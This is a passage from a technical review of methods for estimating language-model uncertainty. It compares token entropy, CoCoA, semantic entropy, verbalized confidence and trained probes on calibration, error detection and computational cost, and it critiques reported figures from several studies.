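| Rowen Hybrid | 44.9% | 30.0% | 60.8 | 7.7 |
| Search only when the first answer is wrong | 56.8% | 37.5% | 1.7 | 0.7 |

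On simple questions, maximum entropy was at least as accurate as the specialized methods and needed far fewer calls. It was most useful on TriviaQA, where searching on every question lowered accuracy from 63.6% to 61.0%. With maximum entropy, the system searched on only 22% of those questions, and accuracy rose to 65.0%.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe the uncertainty scores as comparable to the specialized methods on multi-fact questions, but the table shows maximum entropy four to five points behind the best specialized method. Maximum entropy triggered a search on at least 95% of these questions, so it did little to separate questions that needed a search from those that didn't. The specialized methods probably did better because they could search more than once.

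The savings also depend on how much the operator pays for searches and for model calls. Compared with always searching, maximum entropy saved about 0.2 searches per question but added 0.8 model calls, because the model had to answer from memory first. The reported call counts are too low for consistency-based scores such as the Laplacian, because they equal one call plus the number of searches and leave out the extra answers that these scores need.

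The last row of the table shows how much better a perfect detector of wrong answers would do. Averaged over the six datasets, the AUROC for predicting whether the model's answer from memory was correct was only 0.68 for mean token entropy, 0.67 for maximum entropy and 0.63 for the Laplacian score. DRAGIN had an AUROC of just 0.52, so its good accuracy can't come from recognizing what the model knows.

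Even a perfect detector of a model's uncertainty can't show whether a search will help. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the six datasets, the model answered 10.6% of questions correctly from memory and 10.0% after a single search. The system searched on almost every question when it used maximum entropy as its uncertainty estimate, which was a reasonable response to the model's uncertainty but didn't make its answers more accurate.

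## Which scores are well calibrated?

The CoCoA paper doesn't show whether its scores are well calibrated, because it measures PRR, which depends only on how the scores rank the answers. The evidence on calibration comes from other studies, and their results depend heavily on how the researchers converted raw scores into confidence.

### Turning a raw score into a probability

The three-token answer in the earlier example had a negative log-probability of 1.02, which corresponds to a sequence probability of 0.36. The chance that the answer is correct could be much higher than 0.36 if the model has many other ways of wording the same fact, or much lower if it has learned something false. Similarly, answers that match 70% of the samples aren't necessarily correct 70% of the time.

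The simplest conversion is linear scaling, which stretches the scores to fill the range from 0 to 1:

confidence = (highest score − score) / (highest score − lowest score)

If the scores in a dataset run from 0 to 4, an answer with a score of 1.02 gets a confidence of 0.75. If they run from 0 to 12, the same answer gets 0.92. Quantile scaling uses the answer's rank instead, so an answer that is more uncertain than 30% of the others gets 0.7. With this method, average confidence is always about 0.5, even for a model that is right 90% of the time.

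Neither method uses any information about which answers are correct, which an engineer has to get from a separate set of labelled answers. In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, Vashurin and colleagues tested two ways of using such a set. One sorts the labelled answers into bins by uncertainty and uses the average quality in each bin as the confidence for new answers that fall in it. If 150 of the 200 labelled answers with scores between 1.0 and 1.2 are correct, a new answer with a score of 1.02 gets a confidence of 0.75.

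With bins, confidence can rise as uncertainty rises if a more uncertain bin happens to contain a higher share of correct answers. The other method, isotonic regression, prevents this by fitting a curve that never rises as uncertainty increases. If accuracy in four successive bins of equal size is 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, it replaces the middle two values with their average, 0.65. The version in the benchmark also gives flat stretches of the curve a slight slope, so that answers with different scores don't get the same confidence.

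### CoCoA compared with sequence probability

Hobelsberger and colleagues also measured the calibration of both scores in their tests on Llama 3.2 3B. Three of the datasets had 500 questions each, and SQuAD had 310 after the researchers removed unanswerable questions.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Mean confidence, sequence probability | Mean confidence, CoCoA | ECE, sequence probability | ECE, CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
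| BoolQ | 79% | 58.7% | 65.2% | 0.203 | 0.160 |
| SQuAD | 89% | 78.0% | 83.2% | 0.122 | 0.062 |
| TriviaQA | 61% | 65.2% | 68.7% | 0.147 | 0.167 |
| GSM8K | 68–69% | 64.6% | 65.2% | 0.104 | 0.081 |

CoCoA had a lower ECE than sequence probability on three of the four datasets. On GSM8K, for example, it was better calibrated but had a lower AUROC. The researchers recommend CoCoA for applications that need calibrated confidence, and sequence probability where ranking matters most.

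However, the conversion to confidence may explain much of CoCoA's advantage. The researchers scaled the scores linearly, but used the 98th percentile in place of the highest score so that a few extreme scores wouldn't distort the scale. They took this range from the test questions themselves, so the confidence in each answer depends on the other questions in the test, although this doesn't leak the correct answers. An operator would have to fix the range in advance and might get a different ECE.

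CoCoA's mean confidence was higher than that of sequence probability on every dataset, perhaps because CoCoA gives full confidence whenever all the samples agree. On BoolQ, SQuAD and GSM8K, both scores were underconfident on average, so the higher one was closer to the actual accuracy. On TriviaQA both were overconfident, so the higher one was further away. CoCoA's three wins and one loss match this pattern exactly. (The paper gives CoCoA's mean confidence as 65.219% on both BoolQ and GSM8K, so one of these may be a misprint.)

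BoolQ shows how large the effect of scale can be. Sequence probability has an ECE of 0.203 there, all of it from confidence being too low. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, and here the two are equal, so confidence didn't exceed accuracy in any bin. A curve fitted to labelled answers could correct this error.

The smaller differences may also be due to chance, and the paper gives no margins of error. If 500 answers were spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated score would have a measured ECE of about 0.04, because accuracy in a bin of 50 answers is a noisy estimate. CoCoA's lead of 0.023 on GSM8K is therefore weak evidence that it is better calibrated.

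The benefit of accepting only answers with a CoCoA confidence above 0.8 varied by dataset. The last column of the table, calculated from Hobelsberger and colleagues' figures, shows how many of the rejected answers were correct.

| Dataset | Accuracy, all answers | Accuracy, accepted answers | Share accepted | Rejected answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 79.0% | 90.9% | 32.8% | 73% |
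| SQuAD | 89.0% | 96.0% | 72.3% | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 87.1% | 52.8% | 31% |
| GSM8K | 68.0% | 89.2% | 38.8% | 55% |

The threshold worked best on TriviaQA, where most of the rejected answers were wrong. On BoolQ, the system rejected two thirds of the answers, and nearly three quarters of those were correct. The same threshold can therefore reject many more correct answers on one kind of question than on another.

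### Asking the model how sure it is

Verbalized confidence is already on a 0-to-100 scale, so it doesn't need converting, but models tend to overstate it. On GSM8K, the model in Hobelsberger and colleagues' study stated an average confidence of 98.8% and got 65.1% of the answers right. Its stated confidence was also nearly useless for ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.548.

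The researchers tried to improve it by collecting five answers to each question, each with its own stated confidence:

confidence = sum of stated confidence for answers that match the majority / sum of all stated confidence

If the model gives five answers at 90% confidence and three of them agree, the result is 270/450 = 0.6. When a model gives nearly the same confidence every time, as this one did on GSM8K, the formula gives roughly the share of answers that agree. Most of the improvement probably comes from consistency rather than from the model's own estimates.

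The table shows ECE for a single answer and for the two ways of collecting five.

| Dataset | One answer | Five answers from one call | Five separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.183 | 0.146 | 0.168 |
| SQuAD | 0.124 | 0.118 | 0.113 |
| TriviaQA | 0.309 | 0.216 | 0.233 |
| GSM8K | 0.335 | 0.129 | 0.145 |

Verbalized confidence, with five answers from one call, had a lower ECE on BoolQ than CoCoA (0.146 against 0.160). On TriviaQA, the average similarity between five sampled answers had the lowest ECE, at 0.134. CoCoA was therefore the best-calibrated method on only two of the four datasets.

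These comparisons are less reliable than the one between CoCoA and sequence probability. CoCoA used ten samples and the other multi-sample methods used five. The methods also scored different answers. On TriviaQA, about 50% of the answers were correct in the tests of verbalized confidence and average similarity, compared with 61% in the tests of CoCoA and sequence probability.

Some of the published figures also contradict each other. For verbalized confidence with five answers on GSM8K, mean confidence was 47% and accuracy was at least 75%, so ECE should be at least 0.28, but the reported values are 0.129 and 0.145. The figures for average similarity on SQuAD have the same problem. In each case, at least one number must be wrong or come from a different set of answers.

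The paper's text is also inconsistent with its table on how to collect samples for average similarity. According to the text, a single call gives better calibration, but in the table separate calls have the lower ECE (0.134 against 0.162 on TriviaQA, and 0.149 against 0.186 on SQuAD).

Verbalized confidence may work better with more capable models. In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, Vashurin and colleagues tested how well it ranks answers, using several prompts. Some asked for a number along with the answer, some asked in a second message, and one had the model choose from a list of phrases expressing confidence. With GPT-4o-mini, the best prompt had an average PRR of 0.40 over three datasets, close to the 0.42 of the best consistency-based measures. With Stable LM 2 12B, the gap was much larger (0.25 against 0.38). The prompt also mattered, since the list of phrases had a PRR of only 0.21 with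 GPT-4o-mini.

The kind of score that did best also depended on the task. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, GPT-4o-mini's verbalized confidence reached a PRR of 0.44, while no consistency-based measure exceeded 0.32. On TriviaQA, the best verbalized score reached 0.55 and the best consistency-based measures reached 0.60.

### Results on more models

*The Origins of Stochasticity* compares 21 uncertainty methods, not including CoCoA, on five models and three benchmarks: TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The models are DeepSeek-V3 and four small open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. They answered either directly or after writing out their reasoning, and this choice changed the results a great deal. The table compares sequence probability with average pairwise dissimilarity on TriviaQA.

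| Model and setting | ECE, sequence probability | ECE, pairwise dissimilarity | AUROC, sequence probability | AUROC, pairwise dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, direct answer | 0.217 | 0.378 | 0.847 | 0.757 |
| Qwen3 4B, with reasoning | 0.441 | 0.131 | 0.654 | 0.882 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, direct answer | 0.518 | 0.190 | 0.597 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, with reasoning | 0.476 | 0.047 | 0.604 | 0.856 |

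Sequence probability was better on both measures for Qwen's direct answers and worse in the other three cases. The paper ranks pairwise dissimilarity and the Laplacian score as the best methods overall.

Much of the difference in ECE again seems to come from scale. For Llama with reasoning, the ECE of sequence probability was 0.476, the largest gap in any bin was 0.477, and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, was 0.475. All three would equal the model's accuracy if every confidence were 0. Sequence probability is close to 0 here because it is the product of the probabilities of hundreds of tokens, whether or not the final answer is right. A fitted curve could correct the scale, but it couldn't raise the AUROC from 0.604 to 0.856.

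A useless score can even have a better ECE than a useful one. When Qwen3 4B wrote programs directly, one token-based score had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 and a Brier score of exactly 0.25, which means it gave every program a confidence of 0.5. About 67% of the programs were correct, so its ECE was 0.17. BSDetector, which combines stated confidence with consistency, had a slightly worse ECE of 0.184, although its AUROC was 0.757.

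Verbalized confidence can also have a low ECE without ranking right answers above wrong ones. On GSM8K, Llama 3.2 3B's confidence scores had an ECE of 0.749 when it answered directly and 0.044 with reasoning, the lowest of any method in that setting. But their AUROC was 0.466 without reasoning and 0.459 with it, so in both cases wrong answers tended to have slightly higher confidence than right ones. Even with the low ECE, confidence and accuracy differed by 97 percentage points in at least one bin.

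*The Origins of Stochasticity* also concludes that larger models tend to be better calibrated, on the grounds that they were more accurate and had lower average uncertainty. This doesn't follow, since a model can become more accurate and still be overconfident. The paper's ECE figures are mixed. For direct answers to TriviaQA, the ECE of sequence probability was lower for the larger Qwen model than for the smaller one (0.217 versus 0.524), but higher for the larger Llama model than for the smaller one (0.518 versus 0.290).

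### What remains after recalibration

Recalibration should remove most of the differences in ECE between scores, but not the differences in ranking, if there are enough labelled answers and new questions resemble the labelled ones. On GSM8K, a fitted curve could lower the ECE of sequence probability to CoCoA's level or below. Sequence probability also has the higher AUROC there, and no curve that preserves the order of the answers could raise CoCoA's AUROC to match. With labelled data, sequence probability would therefore be the better choice on GSM8K, even though CoCoA was better calibrated in the original test.

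The LM-Polygraph results support recalibration but don't test this prediction directly. Vashurin and colleagues fitted their recalibration curves on 1,000 held-out examples from each dataset and measured the average squared difference between confidence and answer quality. Binning and isotonic regression did better than linear and quantile scaling for almost every score. But this measure depends on ranking as well as calibration, so it can't show whether the scores ended up equally well calibrated. The benchmark also doesn't include CoCoA, and a direct test would recalibrate CoCoA and sequence probability on the same labelled answers, then compare them on new questions.

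Isotonic regression also had almost no effect on ranking. PRR changed by at most 0.001 for every score except one version of eccentricity, where it fell by 0.031. Binning had larger effects in both directions. PRR fell by 0.375 for the number of distinct meanings and rose by 0.784 for P(true). P(true) had probably ranked the answers backwards, and binning can correct this because it allows confidence to rise with uncertainty.

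The researchers fitted each curve on all the datasets combined, which can hide errors on particular tasks. Suppose that translations with a negative log-probability of 3 are good 90% of the time, but trivia answers with the same score are right only 30% of the time. If there are equal numbers of each, the curve gives them all a confidence of 0.6, which is correct on average but off by 30 percentage points for each task. An operator who handles several kinds of questions needs to check calibration on each kind separately, and again after changing the model, the prompt or the search system.

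### Guarantees about accepted answers

Calibration describes average behaviour and doesn't limit how often a system will be wrong. Conformal methods use labelled examples to set such a limit. They assume that new questions come from the same source as the labelled ones, but they don't need the uncertainty score to be calibrated. The limit can apply to three things that are easy to confuse.

**Sets of answers.** The conformal method described earlier for multiple-choice questions returns a set of options that contains the correct one about 90% of the time. ConU, one of the methods in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, applies the same idea to sampled answers. A system could respond only when the set contains a single answer, but the 90% guarantee wouldn't apply to those responses. Suppose 50 of 100 sets contain one answer, and the 10 sets that miss the correct answer are all among those 50. The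 system would then be wrong on 20% of the questions it answers.

An engineer can also limit the chance that the system accepts a wrong answer. With 99 wrong answers in the labelled data, the engineer sorts them by uncertainty and sets the threshold at the fifth lowest. A new wrong answer is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among them, so it has a 5% chance of falling below the threshold and being accepted. But the error rate among accepted answers can be much higher than 5%. Suppose a system gets 600 of 1,000 questions wrong. It will accept about 30 of the wrong answers, and if the score is so weak that it accepts only 70 of the 400 correct ones, about 30% of the accepted answers will be wrong.

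Operators usually care about the error rate among accepted answers. To bound it, an engineer fixes a threshold, counts the errors among the labelled answers that pass it, and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate. In Hobelsberger and colleagues' test on TriviaQA, 34 of the 264 accepted answers were wrong, or 13%. If they had fixed the threshold and the scale in advance, this result would show with 95% confidence that the true error rate was below about 17%. An engineer who tries many thresholds and picks the best one has to correct for that, or the limit will be too low.

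The seven measures in *The Origins of Stochasticity* don't test any of these guarantees. Its "coverage" measure averages the error rate among accepted answers as the system accepts more of them, so it describes past performance without setting a limit on future errors.

A guarantee can work with any score, but a score that ranks answers badly makes the system reject more questions. Strict error limits also require a lot of labelled data. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of accepted answers are wrong, an engineer needs at least 299 accepted answers with no errors. A limit of 0.1% would require about 3,000.

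## How much computation does each estimate cost?

Sequence probability, perplexity and mean token entropy add almost no computation, because the model already computes token probabilities while it generates the answer. Consistency-based scores and CoCoA need extra answers and comparisons between them. Some methods avoid most of this extra computation, but they need training in advance.

### Counting the steps

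Suppose a model writes an answer of 100 tokens. Ten extra samples of the same length add 1,000 tokens, so the model writes 11 times as much text as it would for the answer alone.

The program then has to compare the answers. Average dissimilarity, including the version in CoCoA, compares the user's answer with each of the M samples, which takes M comparisons. Scores that use every pair of samples, such as the Laplacian score, take M(M − 1)/2 comparisons. With ten samples, average dissimilarity takes 10 comparisons and a pairwise score takes 45. With twenty, they take 20 and 190. These numbers double if the program has to run an entailment model on each pair in both directions.

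Semantic entropy often needs fewer comparisons, because the program can compare each new answer with one member of each existing group. With ten answers, it compares 9 pairs if they all share a meaning and all 45 pairs if they all differ in meaning.

These comparisons can take a large share of the computation. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes, so the 1,000 extra tokens take an 8-billion-parameter model about 16 trillion operations. DeBERTa-large, a common entailment model, has 435 million parameters and needs about 0.17 trillion operations to read two 100-token answers. Ten comparisons in one direction add about a tenth to the computation used for sampling, but comparing all 45 pairs in both directions takes about as much computation as the sampling. With a 70-billion-parameter model, sampling would take almost nine times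 as much computation, and the comparisons would be a much smaller share of the total.

### Why delay grows less than computation

All 11 answers start from the same prompt, so the model can process it once, keep the results in memory and begin every answer from there. In the example, this reduces the total from 6,600 tokens to 1,600, compared with 600 for a single answer. The reduction is larger for long prompts, such as those that contain retrieved documents. With a 5,000-token prompt, ten extra samples raise the total from 5,100 tokens to 6,100 when the prompt is processed once.

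The model can also write the answers in parallel. It produces each answer one token at a time, and at each step the processor spends much of its time loading the model's weights from memory. Once the weights are loaded, the processor can use them for all 11 answers. Suppose each answer is 100 tokens long, the prompt takes 0.1 seconds to process, and each step takes 0.02 seconds for one answer or 0.025 seconds for 11 together. A single answer then takes 2.1 seconds, and writing 11 in turn takes 22.1 seconds. Writing all 11 together takes 2.6 seconds, about a quarter longer than writing one.

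The benefit is smaller on a busy server, where the processor is already handling many users' requests together and extra samples take capacity from them. The program also has to wait for the longest sample to finish before it can compute the score.

Extra samples take much more computation when the model reasons before answering. If it writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each 100-token answer, ten full samples add 21,000 tokens instead of 1,000. Comparing the samples takes the same amount of computation with or without reasoning, because the program compares only the final answers.

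Keeping the original reasoning and sampling only new final answers takes less computation, again adding 1,000 tokens. But the answers may then agree because they all rely on the same mistake in the reasoning. In Soudani and colleagues' tests of search systems, repeating only the final step ranked answers less well than repeating the whole run.

### Measured times

In *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) timed several methods on a single 80 GB A100 graphics processor. The models ranked 20 items, such as books or news stories, for a user. Each uncertainty score was used to detect rankings whose top ten left out the item the user had chosen.

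| Method | Extra work per ranking | Llama 3.1 8B, 45,163 rankings | Qwen3 8B, 4,000 rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ranking | None | 24 h 32 min | 2 h 36 min |
| Token-probability scores | One pass through a short-answer prompt | 8 h 2 min | 1 h 28 min |
| Decomposed uncertainty | Five passes with the items in different orders | 22 h 11 min | 3 h 26 min |
| Self-consistency | Five sampled rankings | 121 h 53 min | 13 h 25 min |

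Self-consistency took about 122 hours with Llama and 13 with Qwen, mainly because Llama had 11 times as many rankings to process. Each ranking took 9.7 seconds with Llama and 12.1 with Qwen, which ran with its reasoning mode off. Both were about five times as long as the original ranking took, as expected with five samples.

With Llama, five passes through a prompt took about a fifth as long as sampling five rankings, and with Qwen they took a quarter as long. A pass is much faster because the model reads the prompt and returns probabilities for a one-letter answer, instead of writing out a whole ranking token by token.

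Wu and colleagues call the times indicative because they used different batch sizes for different methods. The times are also totals for a long queue of work, so they don't show how long one user would wait if the samples ran in parallel.

The extra computation helped little in this test. With Llama, self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.533, barely better than chance, while one of the token-probability scores reached 0.628 in about a fifteenth of the time. That score is the sum of the probabilities that the model gives to its ten top-ranked items when asked for a single item. With Qwen, both scores were worse than chance (0.381 for self-consistency and 0.447 for the token-probability score), and decomposed uncertainty did best, at 0.559.

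These results may not carry over to ordinary questions. Nearly half of each model's rankings repeated the order of the items in the prompt or, with Llama, often reversed it. Samples that copy the same order will match even if the model can't predict what the user wants.

### How many samples are enough?

Each extra sample reduces the error less than the one before, and halving the error takes four times as many samples. In the earlier example, where ten samples left a typical error of 0.16 in the estimated dissimilarity, five would leave 0.22 and forty 0.08.

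More samples also reveal little when the model nearly always gives the same answer. In one test in *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026), all the samples had the same meaning on 46% of questions with three samples per question, and on 40% with ten.

In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) used three models and four datasets to measure the effect of sample count. They also proposed a Bayesian estimator of semantic entropy that gets more information from each sample. The table gives AUROC averaged over the 12 model-dataset combinations.

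| Score | No extra samples | Two samples | Five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of one answer | 0.637 | – | – |
| Semantic entropy from counts | – | 0.677 | 0.765 |
| Bayesian semantic entropy | – | 0.749 | 0.781 |

Counting does badly with two samples because they either agree or disagree, so the entropy can only be 0 or 0.69. Weighting the groups by probability helped only a little, with an average AUROC of at most 0.696.

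The Bayesian method allows for meanings that the samples may have missed. It treats the probabilities of the meanings as unknown and averages the entropy over the values they could have. In its simplest form, with K possible meanings and M samples, the estimate is:

estimated entropy = ψ(Kα + M + 1) − sum over meanings of (α + c) / (Kα + M) × ψ(α + c + 1)

Here c is the number of samples with a given meaning, α controls how much weight the starting assumption gets, and ψ is the digamma function. If there are three possible meanings, α is 1 and all the samples agree, the Bayesian estimate is 0.78 with two samples and 0.47 with ten, because agreement among ten samples is stronger evidence than agreement between two. Counting gives 0 in both cases.

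The full method also uses sequence probabilities. If the two samples are "Paris", with a probability of 0.5, and "It is in Paris", with 0.3, then their shared meaning must have a probability of at least 0.8, and the method excludes any possibility that would give it less. This makes the estimate useful even with one sample, because an answer with a probability near 1 leaves almost no probability for other meanings.

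An operator can also vary the number of samples by question, sampling until the variance of the entropy estimate is low enough, so harder questions get more samples. Ciosek and colleagues report needing only 59% as many samples as the earlier method for the same AUROC, or about six instead of ten. The stopping rule is printed in their paper with the inequality reversed.

Most of the benefit of sampling comes from the first few samples. Compared with the log-probability of one answer, the first two samples raised the Bayesian method's AUROC by an average of 0.056 each, and the next three by only 0.011 each. If token probabilities are available, two or three samples may therefore be a better use of computation than ten. However, on Mistral Small 24B, the method needed at least three samples to beat the best score without entropy.

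If a program chooses the number of samples as it goes, it can't run them all in parallel, so six samples drawn one after another could take longer than ten drawn together. Drawing them in batches of two or three would be a compromise.

The Bayesian method also needs preparation, because it has to learn how many different meanings the answers to a question usually have. For this, Ciosek and colleagues used 100 answers to each of 200 questions per dataset, then tested the method on other questions from the same dataset. An operator who generated the same 20,000 answers and then saved four answers per question would need 5,000 questions to make up for the preparation. The estimates could be worse on a new kind of question whose answers can have many more meanings.

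### Predicting agreement without extra samples

CoCoA Light needs less computation than CoCoA because it predicts the dissimilarity instead of measuring it. To train the predictor, Vashurin and colleagues first compute the average dissimilarity for a set of training questions from sampled answers, as in CoCoA. They also record the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, from a middle layer. A small neural network then learns to predict the dissimilarity from these activations. This training doesn't require anyone to mark answers right or wrong. For a new question, the model generates one answer and the small network predicts its dissimilarity.

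The table gives PRR averaged over the three main models in the CoCoA experiments, with sequence probability as the confidence term.

| Task | Sequence probability | CoCoA Light | Full CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.453 | 0.481 | 0.490 |
| Translation | 0.379 | 0.499 | 0.507 |
| Summaries | 0.272 | 0.303 | 0.322 |

On average, CoCoA Light kept about five sixths of the full method's gain over sequence probability. On question answering with Llama, CoCoA Light and full CoCoA had almost equal PRRs, at 0.449 and 0.451. CoCoA Light lost the most on harder reasoning. On GSM8k with Gemma 3 12B, using perplexity as the confidence term, PRR fell from 0.439 for full CoCoA to 0.353 for CoCoA Light, still above the 0.275 for perplexity alone.

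Replacing the samples with a prediction can improve the consistency term. For Llama's translations, the predicted dissimilarity had a PRR of 0.458 on its own, compared with 0.421 for the measured dissimilarity. A few samples give a noisy measurement, and the network may smooth out some of that noise by learning from thousands of examples.

The training sets had between 1,461 and 10,000 examples per dataset. At ten samples per question, the model has to generate 100,000 extra answers in advance for a training set of 10,000 questions. The predictor then saves ten samples on each new question, so it offsets the initial sampling once the number of new questions equals the size of the training set. An operator who changes the model has to train the predictor again, and the method works only with access to the model's activations.

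We can infer little from these results about new kinds of questions, because the training questions came from the same datasets as the test questions. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, tested a similar idea on unfamiliar tasks. They estimate that ordinary semantic entropy takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as generating a single answer. Their probe is a simple linear classifier that predicts from the model's activations at one token whether semantic entropy is high or low. Training it also uses ten samples per question and no correctness labels.

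The probe can run before the model generates any of the answer, using the activations at the end of the prompt. A system could then decline a question without generating an answer. This version was slightly less accurate than one using the activations at the end of the answer.

To check that the probe responds to uncertainty, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B passages containing the answers to TriviaQA questions. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although it had been trained only on questions without passages. But the researchers think the probe predicted entropy so well on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, partly because it had learned a shortcut. It could recognize yes-or-no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings.

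The researchers compared these probes with others trained directly on whether answers were correct. On tasks in the training data, the two did about equally well at detecting wrong answers. On other tasks, the semantic entropy probes had a higher AUROC, by an average of 0.02 to 0.10 depending on the model and answer length. They still didn't match semantic entropy computed from ten samples. All the models tested are now old, but these results are better evidence of how probes perform on new kinds of questions than the CoCoA Light results.

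Once trained, a predictor seems to give the most accuracy for the computation it uses on familiar questions, but sampling a few actual answers from the model is safer on unfamiliar ones.

### Trying free signals first

A cascade first computes the score that takes the least computation, and computes one that takes more only if the first is inconclusive. Liu built a cascade that starts with mean token entropy. It flags the answer as uncertain if entropy is clearly high and accepts it if entropy is clearly low. Otherwise, it measures how similar the question is to other questions, on the theory that a model is less likely to know about unusual topics.

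In a test on 401 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, token entropy alone was enough for 228 (57%). The paper's claim of 57% cost savings comes from this result, but the saving applies only to the second check, which takes about 2 milliseconds. The cascade used no extra samples, so the result doesn't show that it can avoid 57% of the computation they require. Liu also puts the cascade's total computation at 71.6% of what running both checks on every question would take. That figure makes sense only if the two checks take about the same amount of computation, although the paper describes the first as free.

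The cascade was also barely more accurate than chance, which is an AUROC of 0.5. It scored 0.538, compared with 0.532 for running both checks, and fell to 0.486 in cross-validation, which tests a method on data it wasn't tuned on. The paper reports a better result on GSM8K, where answering only the half of the questions with the lowest uncertainty raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%. But that test used token entropy alone, and choosing the shortest responses instead raised accuracy further, to 96.0%.

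A cascade could save much more if its second step were sampling. If a score that needs no extra samples settled 57% of questions and the rest got ten samples each, the average would be 4.3 extra samples per question. The main risk is that the system would never check wrong answers that pass the first step. In Liu's tests, token entropy ranked errors better than chance in half of TruthfulQA's 24 categories, with an AUROC of 0.658, but worse than chance in the other half, with 0.395. In the second group, wrong answers tended to have lower entropy than right ones, so a cascade would be more likely to accept them.

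## When does agreement among answers mislead?

Agreement can mislead when a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, because the mistake then looks certain. Low agreement can also mislead, since a model may give a different correct answer each time and make good answers look doubtful.

### The same wrong answer every time

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied stable errors, which a model repeats in every sample. For each question, they compared the greedy answer with 15 samples drawn at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a wrong greedy answer as a stable error if an entailment model classified all 16 answers as having the same meaning, and as an inconsistent error otherwise.

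The researchers then tested how well several methods distinguished each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives AUROC averaged over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two datasets, TriviaQA and SciQ (science questions).

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Stable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(true) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
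| Trained probe | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The low score for semantic entropy follows almost directly from how the researchers selected the errors. Entropy is at its minimum when all the samples agree, so a correct answer can at most look as certain as a stable error. The result for token probabilities is more informative because the selection didn't determine it in advance. Token probabilities kept a weak signal, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.63 depending on the model and dataset. The probe, a small network that predicts errors from the model's activations, did much better, but it needs training on answers already marked right or wrong.

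Larger models don't seem to solve the problem. Tan and colleagues compared nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while stable errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Stable errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

On hard questions, strong agreement may barely raise the chance that an answer is correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) uses 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Strong agreement therefore raised the chance of a correct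 answer only from 48%, the model's overall accuracy, to 52%. GPT-4.1 mini reached 80% agreement less often, in 62% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those.

The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with one prompt and known versions. Both models got 48% right, but GPT-4.1's answers still agreed with each other more. On average, 89% of its samples gave the majority answer, compared with 82% for mini. When Ding shuffled the answer options, part of this agreement turned out to come from the options' positions rather than from knowledge.

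### Is measuring agreement only clustering?

Chen and colleagues argue that most uncertainty methods are a form of unsupervised clustering, which groups data by similarity without using correct labels. Semantic entropy fits this description well because it groups the answers and measures how they spread over the groups. The Laplacian score does too, since it uses the mathematics of spectral clustering, a standard way to find groups in a graph.

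The case for counting P(true) as a clustering method is weaker. It rests on a plot of a model's activations, in which answers with a high P(true) lie apart from answers with a low one. But a classifier trained on correct labels could produce the same kind of separation, so the plot doesn't show that P(true) works by clustering.

Chen and colleagues also found that different methods flag different questions. They ran Qwen2.5 32B on QASC, a set of science questions, and listed the most uncertain questions according to each method. For each pair of methods, they divided the number of questions on both lists by the number on at least one. The last row of the table shows the value calculated for random lists.

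| Methods compared | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and Laplacian score | 0.134 | 0.166 | 0.266 |
| Semantic entropy and P(true) | 0.080 | 0.159 | 0.229 |
| Laplacian score and P(true) | 0.224 | 0.319 | 0.404 |
| Two random lists | 0.053 | 0.111 | 0.176 |

If each list held 100 questions, the lists would share about 15 questions at an overlap of 0.080 and about 37 at 0.224. Random lists would share about 10. The overlap is low, but it comes from one model and one dataset. Ties may also have reduced it, because many questions can have exactly the same semantic entropy.

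Both methods may still work despite the low overlap, because two scores can detect errors on different questions. Combining them should then help. To know whether that happened here, one would need to count how many of the flagged answers were wrong.

The central objection is that agreement measures a model's consistency and not the truth. That is correct, but agreement can still help predict which answers are right. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. All its samples agree on 600 of the right answers and 60 of the wrong ones. Agreement then raises the chance that an answer is right from 70% to 91%, and a score that records only whether the samples agree has an AUROC of 0.83. But no threshold on agreement can separate the 60 wrong answers from the 600 right ones. Chen and colleagues make the same point when they reply that easy cases dominate AUROC.

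Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain mathematically why agreement usually predicts truth when a question has one correct answer. If a model spreads its probability so widely that no meaning gets more than 60%, then the correct meaning can't get more than 60% either. Low entropy is less conclusive, because the model may have put nearly all its probability on a wrong answer. But a model that often did this would have a high average loss, where the loss is the negative log-probability of the correct answer. This gives a limit:

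share of confident answers that are wrong ≤ average loss / (−ln(1 − γ) × share of questions answered confidently)

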